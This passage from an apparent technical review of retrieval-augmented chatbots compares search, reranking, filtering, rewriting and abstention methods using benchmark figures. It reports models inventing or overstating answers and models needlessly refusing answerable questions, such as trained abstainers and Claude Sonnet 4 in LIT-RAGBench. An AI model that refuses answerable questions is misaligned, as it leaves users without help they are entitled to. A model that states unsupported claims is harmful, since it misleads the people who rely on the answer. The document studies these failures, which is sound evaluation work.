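The standard hybrid search in these experiments combined keyword and embedding search. Thakur and colleagues compared it with five alternatives for 12 models, each alternative returning five passages. In query rewriting, a language model turns the question into three short search queries. The accuracy column averages the results they list for each model.

| Search | Admitted the gap | Answer accuracy |
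|---|---|---|
| Keyword (BM25) | 59.4% | 65.7% |
| Embedding | 52.2% | 70.6% |
| Hybrid | 54.7% | 70.1% |
| Hybrid and reranker | 52.5% | 71.5% |
| Hybrid and query rewriting | 52.5% | 69.4% |
| Hybrid, query rewriting and reranker | 49.8% | 71.4% |

Models gave more correct answers with embedding search than with keyword search, but they admitted less often that the answer was missing. Adding both a reranker and query rewriting to hybrid search also made all 12 models admit this less often. This fits the finding by Amiraz and colleagues that better search returns more tempting wrong passages. But the differences are small, and only 3 of the 60 single-model comparisons between hybrid search and an alternative were statistically significant, so these results are not a good reason for a firm to choose keyword search.

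The choice of language model mattered far more. With one hybrid search, the share of missing answers that models admitted ranged from 13.0% for Qwen3-Next to 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning. Gemini's rate was high partly because it refused often, and it attempted only 78.7% of the answerable questions. Gemma 4 31B without reasoning had a better balance, admitting 83.3% of the missing answers while attempting 95.7% of the answerable questions.

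### Model size, age and reasoning

A firm can't use a model's size or release date to choose one that will admit when the answer is missing. Across 20 models with published weights, answer accuracy rose with the number of parameters (rank correlation 0.60), but the rate of admitting missing answers did not (−0.24, p = 0.31). Across all 27 models, the correlation between that rate and release date was −0.16 (p = 0.42). With so few models, these tests could have missed a weak correlation.

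If denials count as correct, newer models do better, with a correlation of 0.47. They invented fewer answers to unanswerable questions, but often did so by denying that the thing asked about exists.

Reasoning did not reliably help either. Without retrieval, it made models admit that the answer was missing 14 percentage points less often on average, and denials replaced more than half of the lost abstentions. With one search, it raised that rate by 11.6 points for the six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same amount for the other seven models whose reasoning could be switched on and off.

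The benchmark tests only the two smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, and its newest closed model is Gemini 3 Flash from December 2025, run at a low reasoning setting. The strongest commercial models of late 2026 might do considerably better or worse. The benchmark also covers only one game, one embedding model and one way of splitting pages. Language models wrote the questions and graded the responses, although their grades matched the majority of three human annotators on 96% of 70 sampled responses.

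### Training and instructing models to abstain

Some developers train models specifically to abstain. Thakur and colleagues used one search to compare three such models with the ordinary models they were made from.

| Model | Admitted the gap | Attempted answerable questions | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | – | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
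| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | – | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |

The trained models admitted far more often that the answer was missing, but they also refused many questions they could have answered. Trust-Align was trained to answer only from the documents, while this test also accepts answers from memory. This difference explains only a small part of the refusals, because the search had found the right passage for 91% of the answerable questions.

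The questions that Trust-Align refused were not mainly the difficult ones, either. The other configurations averaged 65.7% accuracy on the questions that the 3B version refused, close to their 68.5% on all answerable questions.

Abstain-R1 did better, but most of the gain came from its prompt. With that prompt, the ordinary 3B model admitted that the answer was missing for 75.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of the answerable ones.

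Prompt wording also matters for models without special training. In a further test, Thakur and colleagues gave six models a single passage and told them to answer only from it. The models declined to answer 93–99% of the unanswerable questions. Setiawan's small models behaved much the same in GRAB-RAG when the evidence was missing. Models can apparently detect that a text lacks an answer much more easily than they can determine whether their own memory contains one.

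The same instruction made the models decline 33–78% of the answerable questions, compared with 5–19% under the usual prompt. Many of these refusals were correct under the instruction, since the single passage supplied was the source of the question in only 46% of cases. A company whose facts appear in no public text loses little by forbidding the model to answer from memory, but it then depends entirely on the search to find the right passage.

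### Refusing questions that the text answers

A model can also refuse to answer even when the answer is in the retrieved text. One question in DeclineCraft was which creature makes a cave spider run away. The top passage listed armadillos, but Gemini 2.5 Flash replied that the context did not contain the answer.

*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models admit that the answer is missing. Its questions are about invented companies and products, so models cannot answer from memory. This makes the test closer to a company chatbot's work than most. The documents contain the answers to 54 questions. The model should abstain on another 60, and the researchers made nearly all of these by removing the relevant documents from the first 54. Each model answered in Japanese and English, and the table shows the average of the two scores.

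| Model | Correct abstention | Needless refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.8% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.2% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.7% | 21.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best of the 15 models at abstaining when the answer was missing, but it also refused answerable questions more often than any other. GPT-5 was nearly as good at abstaining and refused far fewer answerable questions, so a model can reduce one error without an equal increase in the other. Llama did badly at both.

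Models can refuse needlessly when a long table is split up, which is a particular concern for technical manuals. Itai and colleagues split tables that were too long for one passage, repeated the headings in each part and shuffled the parts. Nearly all the models then failed to find the right value, and many abstained even though it was there.

These percentages are rough because, with 54 questions, each refusal changes the rate for one language by almost two points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate was 14.8% in Japanese and 37.0% in English for the same questions. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

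### When retrieval scored below no retrieval

Refusals can become so common that retrieval lowers the number of correct answers. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, describe a research assistant that runs on a laboratory's own computers. They tested three ways of answering 199 questions about biology papers in its collection: a model with no documents, a model given the five nearest documents from a single search, and an agent that could search the collection repeatedly and read the full papers.

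| Model | No documents: correct | No documents: refused | Five documents: correct | Five documents: refused | Agent: correct | Agent: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 33.7% | 22.6% | 12.6% | 74.9% | 70.4% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% | 49.8% | 66.3% | 27.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.7% | 3.0% | 10.1% | 6.0% | 48.2% | 38.2% |

All three models gave fewer correct answers with five documents than with none. For gpt-oss-20b, this was mostly because it ended its turn without a final message on 162 of the 199 questions, which Fischer and colleagues counted as wrong.

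The search supplied abstracts, which seldom contain details from the body of a paper. When the detail needed for an answer was missing, the two Qwen models refused to answer. Without documents, they would have guessed and sometimes been right.

Wrong answers also fell when the models were given five documents instead of none, from 57% of all questions to 29% for Qwen3.8 and from about 40% to 13% for Qwen3.6. If a wrong pressure limit does much more harm than a refusal, fixed retrieval was safer than providing no documents, although both are poor options. Letting the model read the text that contained the answer worked better than either.

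Fischer and colleagues also asked 50 questions twice, once with the source papers in the collection and once without. With the papers removed and web access off, the agent declined 80–92% of the questions, depending on the model, compared with 46.4% for repeated search in DeclineCraft. One likely reason is that the component that reads papers must quote a supporting sentence or abstain. The tests used different questions and models, so they don't prove that this rule caused the difference, but they suggest that repeated search need not make a chatbot overconfident.

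### Questions that the documents partly answer

A technician may ask for the HP-250's pressure limit, weight and service interval in one message, when the collection contains only the last two. The chatbot should then give the weight and service interval and admit that it can't answer the question about the pressure limit. Tests that give one grade per question can't measure whether it does both.

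*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a small pilot from November 2026 with five three-part questions on subjects such as university admission and health charges for immigrants. Mohammadi paired each question with six versions of the reference text, which covered different parts of the question. Two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B, answered each of the 30 combinations five times, and Mohammadi graded each part of an answer separately.

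When the prompt only introduced the reference text, Claude made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts that the text didn't cover, and Llama did so on 90%. Mohammadi then added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the text and to point out any part it didn't cover. The rates fell to 0% for Claude and 6% for Llama. Llama also began to withhold 7% of the answers that the text contained, while Claude withheld none.

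The remaining errors were harder to spot. The models often made a statement stronger than its source. For example, a model answered that the required English score is 6.5, when the text gave 6.5 as the requirement for most programmes. The same error in a manual would turn "most units tolerate 3 bar" into "the limit is 3 bar". A reader could easily miss the change, even with the correct source beside the answer.

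The measured rate of added or strengthened claims depends on who grades the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, as judge, found such claims in 2% of Claude's covered parts and 8% of Llama's, even with the extra instruction. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found them in 17% and 19% of the same answers. Mohammadi graded 30 parts by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with the weaker judge on 20 and the stronger one on 22. Most of the disagreements were about whether an answer had gone slightly beyond its source.

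## Ways to retrieve better passages

A chatbot that says it has no answer is safer than one that guesses, but the technician still needs the pressure limit. If the limit is in the collection and the search missed it, a better retrieval method can find it. Before choosing a method, an operator should find out where the system failed.

### Finding the stage that failed

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) sorts RAG errors into 16 types and assigns each to the stage that causes it: splitting, search, reranking or generation. In one splitting error, a user asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer referred only to "the country", so the search ranked it too low. In a reranking error, the search found the passage that gave a defendant's eight-year sentence, but the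 reranker ranked it too low to reach the language model.

Their diagnostic program works backwards from the wrong answer. If the prompt contained enough of the right passages, the program attributes the error to generation. If it didn't, but the search had found more of them than the reranker passed on, the program attributes the error to the reranker. Otherwise, a language model checks whether the right passages contain the question's key concepts. If they don't, the program attributes the error to splitting, and if they do, to the search.

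For a single answer, a person can go through the same stages in order. This is how it would work for the HP-250.

| Check | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does any document give the HP-250's limit? | The collection lacks the answer, and someone has to add it |
| Does one passage contain both the limit and the name HP-250? | Splitting error |
| Did the search return that passage as a candidate? | Search error |
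| Did the passage stay high enough to reach the prompt? | Ranking error |
| Did the model take the limit from that passage? | Generation error |

The remedies in this section help with splitting, search and ranking errors. None of them can supply an answer that the collection lacks.

Leung and colleagues used their program to improve a system that answered 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine. They replaced fixed-length passages with ones that end at sentence boundaries, fetched more passages and passed more of them to the model.

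| Stage blamed | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 239 | 88 |
| Search | 262 | 130 |
| Reranking | 59 | 28 |
| Generation | 272 | 288 |
| Total | 832 | 534 |

Two simple changes removed more than a third of the errors, but generation errors did not fall, and answers with fabricated content rose from 34 to 53. The split between stages is rough, because the program's choice of stage matched the human annotators' choice for only 57.8% of the 377 errors they checked. The program attributed errors to generation more often than the annotators did, so an operator who relies on it alone might spend money on a better language model when the search is at fault.

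### Hybrid search

Hybrid search runs a keyword search and an embedding search and merges the results. Anthropic's 2024 engineering post *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* gives the example of a user who asks about "Error code TS-999". An embedding search may return text about error codes in general, while a keyword search looks for that exact code. Keyword search also works for names that an embedding model never saw in training. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* gives this as a reason why keyword search remains competitive for drugs and genes.

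The usual keyword formula is BM25. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (2026), which describes a chatbot for drone rules, gives it as a sum over the terms t in the question:

BM25 = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L/L_avg))

Here f is how often the term occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and L_avg is the average passage length. IDF(t) is a weight that is higher for rarer terms, so "HP-250" counts for much more than "pressure". The constants k₁ and b are often 1.2 and 0.75. With these values, a term that occurs ten times in a passage of average length adds only about twice as much to the score as it would if it occurred once.

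BM25 scores and cosine similarities are on different scales, so adding them directly makes little sense. Reciprocal rank fusion uses only each passage's position in the two lists:

fused score = 1/(c + rank in list 1) + 1/(c + rank in list 2)

The constant c is usually 60. The next table applies the formula to invented ranks of three passages for the question about the HP-250's pressure limit.

| Passage | Embedding rank | Keyword rank | Fused score |
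|---|---|---|---|
| HP-250 data sheet, with the limit | 6 | 1 | 1/66 + 1/61 = 0.0315 |
| HP-200 page, with that model's limit | 1 | 9 | 1/61 + 1/69 = 0.0309 |
| HP-250 brochure, without the limit | 20 | 2 | 1/80 + 1/62 = 0.0286 |

With embedding search alone and room for five passages, the data sheet would have been left out of the prompt. After fusion, it is certain to be in the first five, because only the five passages with better embedding ranks could score higher, and one of them, the HP-200 page, scores lower. But the HP-200 page will probably be included in the prompt too, and it would have ranked above the data sheet if its keyword rank had been 5 instead of 9.

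A distance cut-off doesn't work on fused scores, because a passage that comes first in both lists scores 2/61, or 0.0328, however poorly it matches the question. An operator who wants a cut-off has to apply it to the similarity scores before merging the lists.

*From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach, 2026) compared ten methods on 23,088 questions about 7,318 financial documents that mix text and tables. The table shows how often nine of the methods placed the right document among the first five results.

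| Starting method | Addition | Right document in first five |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | None | 64.4% |
| Embedding search | None | 58.7% |
| Embedding search | Hypothetical answer as the query | 54.4% |
| Embedding search | Three rephrased questions | 64.0% |
| Embedding search | Context added to each document | 61.5% |
| Hybrid search | None | 69.5% |
| Hybrid search | Rewriting if the results look poor | 65.8% |
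| Hybrid search | Context added to each document | 71.7% |
| Hybrid search | Reranker | 81.6% |

Hybrid search beat embedding search by almost 11 points. The test somewhat favours keyword search, because a language model rewrote the questions to include details such as the company's name and the year. Technicians' questions will often be vaguer.

Better search improved the answers too, but by less. GPT-4.1-mini got 25.7% of the numerical answers right with embedding search and 28.2% with hybrid search. Even when Akarsu and colleagues supplied the right document, it got only 35.0% right, and GPT-5.4 got 40.3%. In 73 of 100 sampled search failures, a language model judged the main problem to be a table whose layout did not match the question well. Pressure limits are often in such tables.

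Fusion can also make search worse. It gives both lists equal weight, so a poor keyword ranking can pull down a good embedding ranking. This happened in a test in Mangla's *Upgrade the Retriever First* (2026), where embedding search alone found 5.1 percentage points more of the evidence in research papers than the hybrid did. Weighting the two methods' actual scores may help. Akarsu and colleagues reached 72.6% by averaging them, compared with 69.5% for rank fusion. An operator can easily test each list before merging them.

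### Rerankers

Because a reranker reads the question and the passage together, it can compare "HP-250" in one with "HP-200" in the other. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of candidates, so programs use a reranker only on a shortlist.

In Akarsu and colleagues' test, reranking 50 candidates produced the largest gain of any addition, from 69.5% to 81.6%. The commercial reranker's makers had tested it specifically on financial documents, so other fields may gain less. Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, used a different reranker on 20 candidates. Their ranking score (0 to 100) rose from 45 to 49 for finance questions, but only from 46 to 47 for an English grammar forum. In their system, reranking took at most 2% of the response time.

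A longer shortlist is more likely to include the right passage. Akarsu and colleagues reached 88.8% with 100 candidates but only 45.8% with 20, which they attribute to the right document often being missing from the shorter list. That can't be the reason, because hybrid search had placed the right document in the first 20 for 87.7% of the questions. The low figure may come from a fault in the test and is not good evidence against short lists.

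A reranker can't recover a passage that the first search missed, and it can demote the right one. The wrong passages that remain after reranking also tend to be more distracting. In DeclineCraft, adding both a reranker and question rewriting made models slightly less likely to respond that an answer was missing. An operator should therefore measure false answers as well as search results after adding a reranker.

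### Filters on product, date and jurisdiction

A filter limits the search to passages with certain labels. If a question contains "HP-250", the program can recognise the code and search only passages labelled with that model. The HP-200 page then can't appear, however similar its text is. If no passage has the label, the search returns nothing, and the chatbot can tell the technician that it has no documents on the HP-250. This warning works only for products that are missing entirely. If the collection contains an HP-250 brochure that doesn't give the pressure limit, the search will still return the brochure.

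Labels for dates and jurisdictions work the same way. They can mark a manual as superseded or record which court made a ruling, which embeddings don't reliably capture. The labels must be accurate, so a manual that covers a whole product series needs a label for every model in it. A technician who services a ten-year-old unit may still need the superseded manual.

Filters do more harm when the program has to guess the label. The dilution study found this for document categories, and Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026) found it for sections in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*. Their program first chose the five sections whose average vectors were closest to the question, then ranked the passages inside them. On 200 Wikipedia articles, the chosen sections contained evidence for only 60–68% of the questions. On about 1,500 research papers with some 22,000 sections, the share fell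 to 17–20%. Searching all passages at once gave better rankings on both collections.

Strict filters are safer when they use only facts the user has stated, such as the model name. If the question doesn't name a model, the chatbot can ask for it.

### Passages stored with their context

Splitting a document into passages can separate a pressure limit from the product's name. Anthropic's 2024 post proposed Contextual Retrieval to fix this. A language model reads the whole document and one passage from it, then writes 50 to 100 tokens explaining where the passage belongs. The program puts this text in front of the passage before building the embedding and keyword indexes.

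In Anthropic's example, a passage says only that "the company's revenue grew by 3%" over the previous quarter. The added text identifies its source as a filing on ACME Corp's results for the second quarter of 2023. For the heat-pump maker, the added text might be "Pressure limits for the HP-200, from the 2024 service manual".

Anthropic measured the share of relevant documents missing from the first 20 results, averaged over several fields:

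| Method | Missing |
|---|---|
| Embedding search | 5.7% |
| With added context | 3.7% |
| With added context and keyword search | 2.9% |
| With added context, keyword search and a reranker | 1.9% |

Only the first step isolates the effect of context on embedding search. The estimated cost was $1.02 per million document tokens, assuming the model provider stores the document between calls at a discount. Anthropic sells such a service and ran the tests itself, so later tests by others matter more.

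Akarsu and colleagues found smaller gains from added context, with improvements of 2.8 points for embedding search and 2.2 points for hybrid search. Kuehlkamp and colleagues tested whether cheaper methods could do as well. They removed the original headings from each document, then had a language model divide it into sections and title them. They compared several kinds of passage with about the same average length, including a placebo that used headings from unrelated documents. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a ranking shows new evidence early.

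| Passages | Wikipedia articles | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 0.362 | 0.098 |
| Fixed length, with model-written context | 0.391 | 0.114 |
| Cut at section boundaries | 0.403 | 0.117 |
| Cut at section boundaries, with wrong headings | 0.403 | 0.109 |
| Cut at section boundaries, with their own headings | 0.413 | 0.125 |

Cutting the text at section boundaries helped more than having a model describe badly cut passages. Adding the right headings helped a little more, and most of the benefit came from the first level of headings. Wrong headings had no effect or did harm, so the gain came from the headings' content. The differences are small, and the study didn't test answers, but manuals already have headings, so using them costs almost nothing.

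Mangla tested whether adding text written by a language model is worthwhile when each passage already has its headings. For each passage, a small model wrote a title, a summary, keywords and some questions that the passage answers. The table shows the gain over headings alone in percentage points. The gain is in the share of evidence found for the research papers, and in the share of retrieved text that is relevant for the software documentation.

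| Search method | Research papers | Software documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | +8.7 | +2.4 |
| Hybrid search | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| Stronger embedding model | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| Hybrid search and reranker | +0.4 | +0.8 |

The additions helped keyword search most, largely because they supplied words that users typed but the passage lacked. They gave almost no gain with a stronger embedding model or a reranker. Anthropic's method did no better than these additions, although it used 5.8 to 8.7 times as many input tokens. Mangla developed the software that writes the additions, which makes the unfavourable results more credible.

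*When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (2026) likewise concludes that model-written context is rarely worth its cost, and recommends adding document titles where they exist. *ConTra* (2026) objects that many earlier tests covered only the first search, although added text can also help a reranker. It proposes training a small model to write the context more cheaply. Mangla did include a reranker and still found little gain, but searched the research papers one at a time, so that test can't show whether context helps distinguish one document from another.

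The heat-pump maker's main problem is telling documents apart, so putting the product name and manual title at the start of every passage is still a sensible first step. The program can copy both from the document without using a language model. Keeping them on the passages sent to the answering model should also help it reject an HP-200 limit, though Mangla cites a study in which such labels in the prompt mostly lowered accuracy.

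Another method, late chunking, adds no text. It runs a whole document through the embedding model and then divides the result into passages, so that each vector reflects the surrounding text. In *Reconstructing Context* (2025), it did almost as well as Contextual Retrieval with less computation. In Mangla's test, however, it found 11.4 points less evidence in research papers than ordinary embeddings from the same model.

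### Training the embedding model on company questions

A company can continue an embedding model's contrastive training with its own data. Each example contains a technician's question, the right passage and some hard negatives, such as the same table for a sister product. This penalises the model for confusing the HP-250 with the HP-200. Leung and colleagues recommend similar training for rerankers and note that even a small amount of labelled data can help.

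Training an embedding model on domain text may improve retrieval no more than switching to a better ready-made model. Tang and Yang's finance-trained model scored below a general-purpose competitor. In Mangla's test, switching from one general model to a stronger one raised scores by 5.8 points on research papers and 7.7 on software documentation.

Both options require the company to embed every passage again and retune any cut-off. A trained model may also learn the products in its examples but not the ones released later. Similarly, Wikum and colleagues' model did far worse on new questions than on its training questions. The company should therefore test a trained model on products that were not in the training data.

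### Rewriting the question

Technicians and manuals often use different words for the same thing. A program can have a language model rewrite the question before the search, for example by replacing the workshop name "blue mix" with the additive's trade name. The model needs a glossary to do this reliably, because the workshop name probably doesn't appear in any public text.

In a popular method, HyDE (hypothetical document embeddings), a language model writes a possible answer, and the search uses that answer's embedding. The answer may be false, but it should resemble the real passage more than the question does. Ferrazzi and colleagues compared HyDE with searching with the original question and with using an agent, a language model that decided whether and how to rewrite the question. The figures are ranking scores from 0 to 100.

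| Query | Finance | Grammar forum | General questions | Claims to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As typed | 45.3 | 45.8 | 43.7 | 66.2 |
| HyDE | 43.5 | 42.8 | 43.9 | 81.1 |
| Agent decides | 43.2 | 44.3 | 51.7 | 83.1 |

They conclude that rewriting is useful in general, and the averages support this. But most of the gain came from the claims, which are statements rather than questions. Both kinds of rewriting made the search worse on the two specialised collections, which are the closest to what a company chatbot would search.

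HyDE is especially risky for facts the model can't know. Raina and Gales (2024), in *Question-Based Retrieval using Atomic Units for Enterprise RAG*, tested it on passages from novels as a stand-in for private documents. With the better of two embedding models, HyDE lowered the share of questions for which the right passage came first from 42.1% to 36.6%. Akarsu and colleagues also got worse results with HyDE on their financial questions, and they attribute the drop to invented figures. If the model guesses that the HP-250's limit is 3 bar, the search moves closer to the HP-200 page, which contains that number.

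Searching with several phrasings is less risky because the original question is still searched too. In the financial test, adding three rephrasings raised the result from 58.7% to 64.0%. Akarsu and colleagues call this benefit negligible, but they compare the method with keyword search, even though it uses embeddings. Their corrective method started with hybrid search and rewrote the question if a language model found no relevant document among the first five. This happened for 63% of the questions, and the final result was 3.7 points below plain hybrid search.

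### Indexing passages by the questions they answer

Raina and Gales also tried changing the index instead of the query. A language model split each passage into single statements or sentences and wrote up to 15 questions about each one. The search then compared the user's question with these stored questions and returned the passages that the closest matches came from.

On the novels, searching stored questions put the right passage first for 55.9% of the questions, compared with 42.1% when searching ordinary passages. The gain on Wikipedia text was smaller, from 76.2% to 80.2%. The method also needs a much larger index. The 2,067 Wikipedia passages became more than 200,000 stored questions, although the researchers could delete over half of them without losing accuracy.

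This could help with manuals, where one table contains many facts. It doesn't solve the problem of similar names, because a generated question such as "What is the pressure limit of the HP-200?" is nearly identical to the technician's question. If the passage has lost its heading, the generated question may not name a product.

### Letting the model direct the search

In agentic search, the language model decides what to look for, reads the results and can search again. In *A-RAG* (2026), for example, one tool takes a question and returns the five closest passages by embedding. Another takes terms of one to three words and returns snippets of the text where they appear.

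Ferrazzi and colleagues compared a fixed sequence of steps with an agent that had one search tool. They used four public datasets: financial questions, general questions, claims to verify against Wikipedia and a forum on English grammar. One test measured whether each system searched only when it should, using three of the datasets. The fixed system used a router, which compares a new question's embedding with a set of valid questions and a set of invalid ones. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of valid questions that led to a search with the share of searches that were for valid questions.

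| Who decides | Finance | Grammar forum | Claims to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (always search) | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Router with example questions | 95.7 | 96.6 | 87.9 |
| Agent | 98.8 | 99.8 | 64.6 |

The agent did slightly better where the subject was clearly defined, and it needed no examples. It ran a search for only 49.3% of the valid claims. Ferrazzi and colleagues write that it searched too often, but its recall and F1 scores imply that it searched too rarely. It may have skipped the search when it treated the facts as already known.

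An operator could use a router to reject questions about unrelated subjects. The router would probably not catch a near miss like the HP-250 question. This test included no near misses, because GPT-4o wrote the invalid questions to be off-topic.

Repeated searching did not replace a reranker. On the finance and grammar datasets, the agent's average ranking score was 43.9, compared with 49.5 for the fixed system with rewriting and reranking. The agent searched again in only 10% of cases, and about half of the documents it then retrieved were the same as before. It also used 3.3 times as many input tokens and 1.9 times as many output tokens as the fixed system, and took 1.5 times as long.

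Ferrazzi and colleagues suggest combining the two systems, with an agent that rewrites questions and a reranker that sorts the results. They compared answers only between larger and smaller models within each system, so the study doesn't show which system gives more correct answers.

Agents have a clearer advantage when they can reach text that a single search can't. Fischer and colleagues' laboratory assistant gave far more correct answers when it could open full papers than when it received five abstracts. For the heat-pump maker, a tool that opens the HP-250 manual at a given page may help more than repeating the same search. But when the answer was missing, repeated search made most models in DeclineCraft less likely to report that.

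### Keyword tools in place of embeddings

An agent may not need an embedding index. In *Keyword search is all you need*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues (2026) gave an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, only tools that search PDF files for exact words or patterns. On five small document sets, its answers scored on average 91% as high as those of ordinary RAG with the same model. On complex company filings, it scored 30% to 33%, against 24% for ordinary RAG. Such a system doesn't need re-indexing when a manual changes.

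*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models on 116 questions about long conversations. Grep is a standard program that finds text matching a pattern. When the search results went straight into the model's prompt, grep beat embedding search in every combination of model and agent software. In the closest result, the model answered 76.7% of questions correctly with grep and 75.0% with embedding search. The widest gap was 86.2% to 62.9%.

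The agent software mattered about as much as the search method. With grep, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 93.1% of the questions correctly in the researchers' software and 76.7% in Claude Code. When the agent software saved results to a file for the model to open, embedding search did better in half of the combinations. With this setup, GPT-5.4's score with grep fell from 93.1% to 55.2%.

The comparison also doesn't fully separate grep from embedding search, because the researchers' own software began every question with 15 results from embedding search, even when the agent could then use only grep. Keyword search may also suit questions about an earlier conversation, since people may well reuse its words. A technician who describes icing in everyday language gives a keyword tool little to match, unless the model searches for "defrost cycle" without being given the term. An agent with both tools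 can look up the exact product code and search for the symptom by meaning.

### Putting whole documents in the prompt

A small collection may not need a search. In 2024, Anthropic suggested putting the whole collection in the prompt if it was under 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages. The prompt then always includes the HP-250 data sheet, and every table stays with its heading.

The main drawback of putting whole documents in the prompt is cost. In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026), prompts with whole documents averaged about 248,000 tokens and cost $0.118, while prompts with passages from embedding search averaged 8,400 tokens and cost $0.0045, excluding the cost of running the search. Providers also discount text repeated from one question to the next, by up to 90% according to Anthropic, so the real difference can be much smaller than 26 to 1.

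*Route Before Retrieve* (2026) reports that long prompts work better with structured documents such as reports and papers, so they may also suit manuals. But models can overlook facts in the middle of a long prompt, and thirty near-identical manuals would give the model thirty tables of pressure limits to confuse. A compromise is to use the product name to select one manual and give the model all of it. If that manual doesn't state the limit, the model has no sister product's number to copy, but it still has to recognise that the limit is missing.

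## Ways to decide whether to answer and to check the answer

A program can use a distance cut-off to guess, with little computation, whether the retrieved text answers the question, but distance only measures how similar the two are. A more direct method is to have a language model read the question and the passages together. The model can check whether the passages contain enough information before the chatbot answers, or whether they support the answer afterwards.

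### Checking whether the text is enough

Joren and colleagues built a sufficiency classifier for the earlier check. It takes a question and the retrieved text and outputs either "sufficient" or "insufficient". It doesn't need a proposed answer.

The table compares several versions on the paper's 115 difficult, hand-labelled questions. The last two methods also need the correct answer, which a working chatbot doesn't have.

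| Method | Needs the correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example | No | 93.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | No | 87.0% |
| FLAMe, a smaller rating model | No | 87.8% |
| TRUE-NLI, which tests whether the text implies the answer | Yes | 82.6% |
| Looking for the answer's wording in the text | Yes | 80.9% |

The best version made eight errors, four of each kind. With so few questions, its true accuracy could be from about 87% to 96%. FLAMe is cheaper, but it reads long text in pieces of 1,600 tokens and can't combine facts from different pieces.

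To keep the correct answers that models give from memory, Joren and colleagues combined the label with the model's own confidence:

1. The answering model estimates the probability that its answer is correct. Commercial models do this by listing their two likeliest answers with a probability for each.
2. FLAMe labels the retrieved text as sufficient or insufficient.
3. A logistic regression, fitted on questions with known answers, combines the two signals into one score.
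4. The system answers only if the score is on the right side of a cut-off.

Moving this cut-off changes the coverage, the share of questions the system answers. At the same coverage, adding the label raised accuracy among answered questions by 2 to 10 percentage points over confidence alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 5 points on HotpotQA when it answered about 70% of the questions. Gemma 2 27B gained nothing on a harder dataset, where it was right only 18.4% of the time and the regression gave the label no weight.

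A heat-pump maker could probably use the label alone, because the model has no memory of the HP-250's limit to fall back on.

Reporting only accuracy can make selective answering look better than it is. In *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026), a different confidence score raised accuracy from 52.6% to 62.0% when the system refused a fifth of the questions, and to 78.0% when it refused half. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) treats neither accuracy nor coverage, the share of questions answered, as enough alone. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) also notes that a cut-off chosen for one coverage on training data can produce a different coverage on new questions.

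### A faster check and its trouble with near misses

Asking a large model about every question adds a second model call. Chen and colleagues built a faster classifier called RINSE, which adds up three scores from small models:

- whether each part of the question has a match in some passage
- whether any passage contains text that a question-answering model prefers to "no answer"
- whether a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, after reading the passages together, is in an internal state typical of sufficient text.

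They tested it on pairs of related examples, one with sufficient text and one without, and measured how often it scored the sufficient one higher. Guessing would give 0.5. Such tests are easy to build badly. On one dataset, just counting how many of the question's words appear in the passage scored 0.993 when the unanswerable questions were unrelated to the passage, but only 0.573 when people had written them about that passage.

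The table separates out the written near misses, which come from the SQuAD 2.0 dataset. GPT-6 Luna used the prompt by Joren and colleagues.

| Method | Average of six datasets | Written near misses |
|---|---|---|
| RINSE | 0.837 | 0.684 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.784 | 0.799 |
| Self-RAG's classifier | 0.746 | 0.752 |

RINSE had the best average and typically took 36.5 milliseconds. GPT-6 Luna's average slightly understates its performance, because it answered only yes or no, which produced many ties, and each tie counted as half. RINSE did worst on the near misses, which matter more for a company with similar products, so the heat-pump maker should probably pay for the larger model.

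Chen and colleagues also put RINSE in front of 12 fairly small language models that already had instructions to say when a question was unanswerable. When the text was insufficient and the models should have refused, the share of questions they answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1%. The share they answered when the text was sufficient also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%.

### Corrective RAG and Self-RAG

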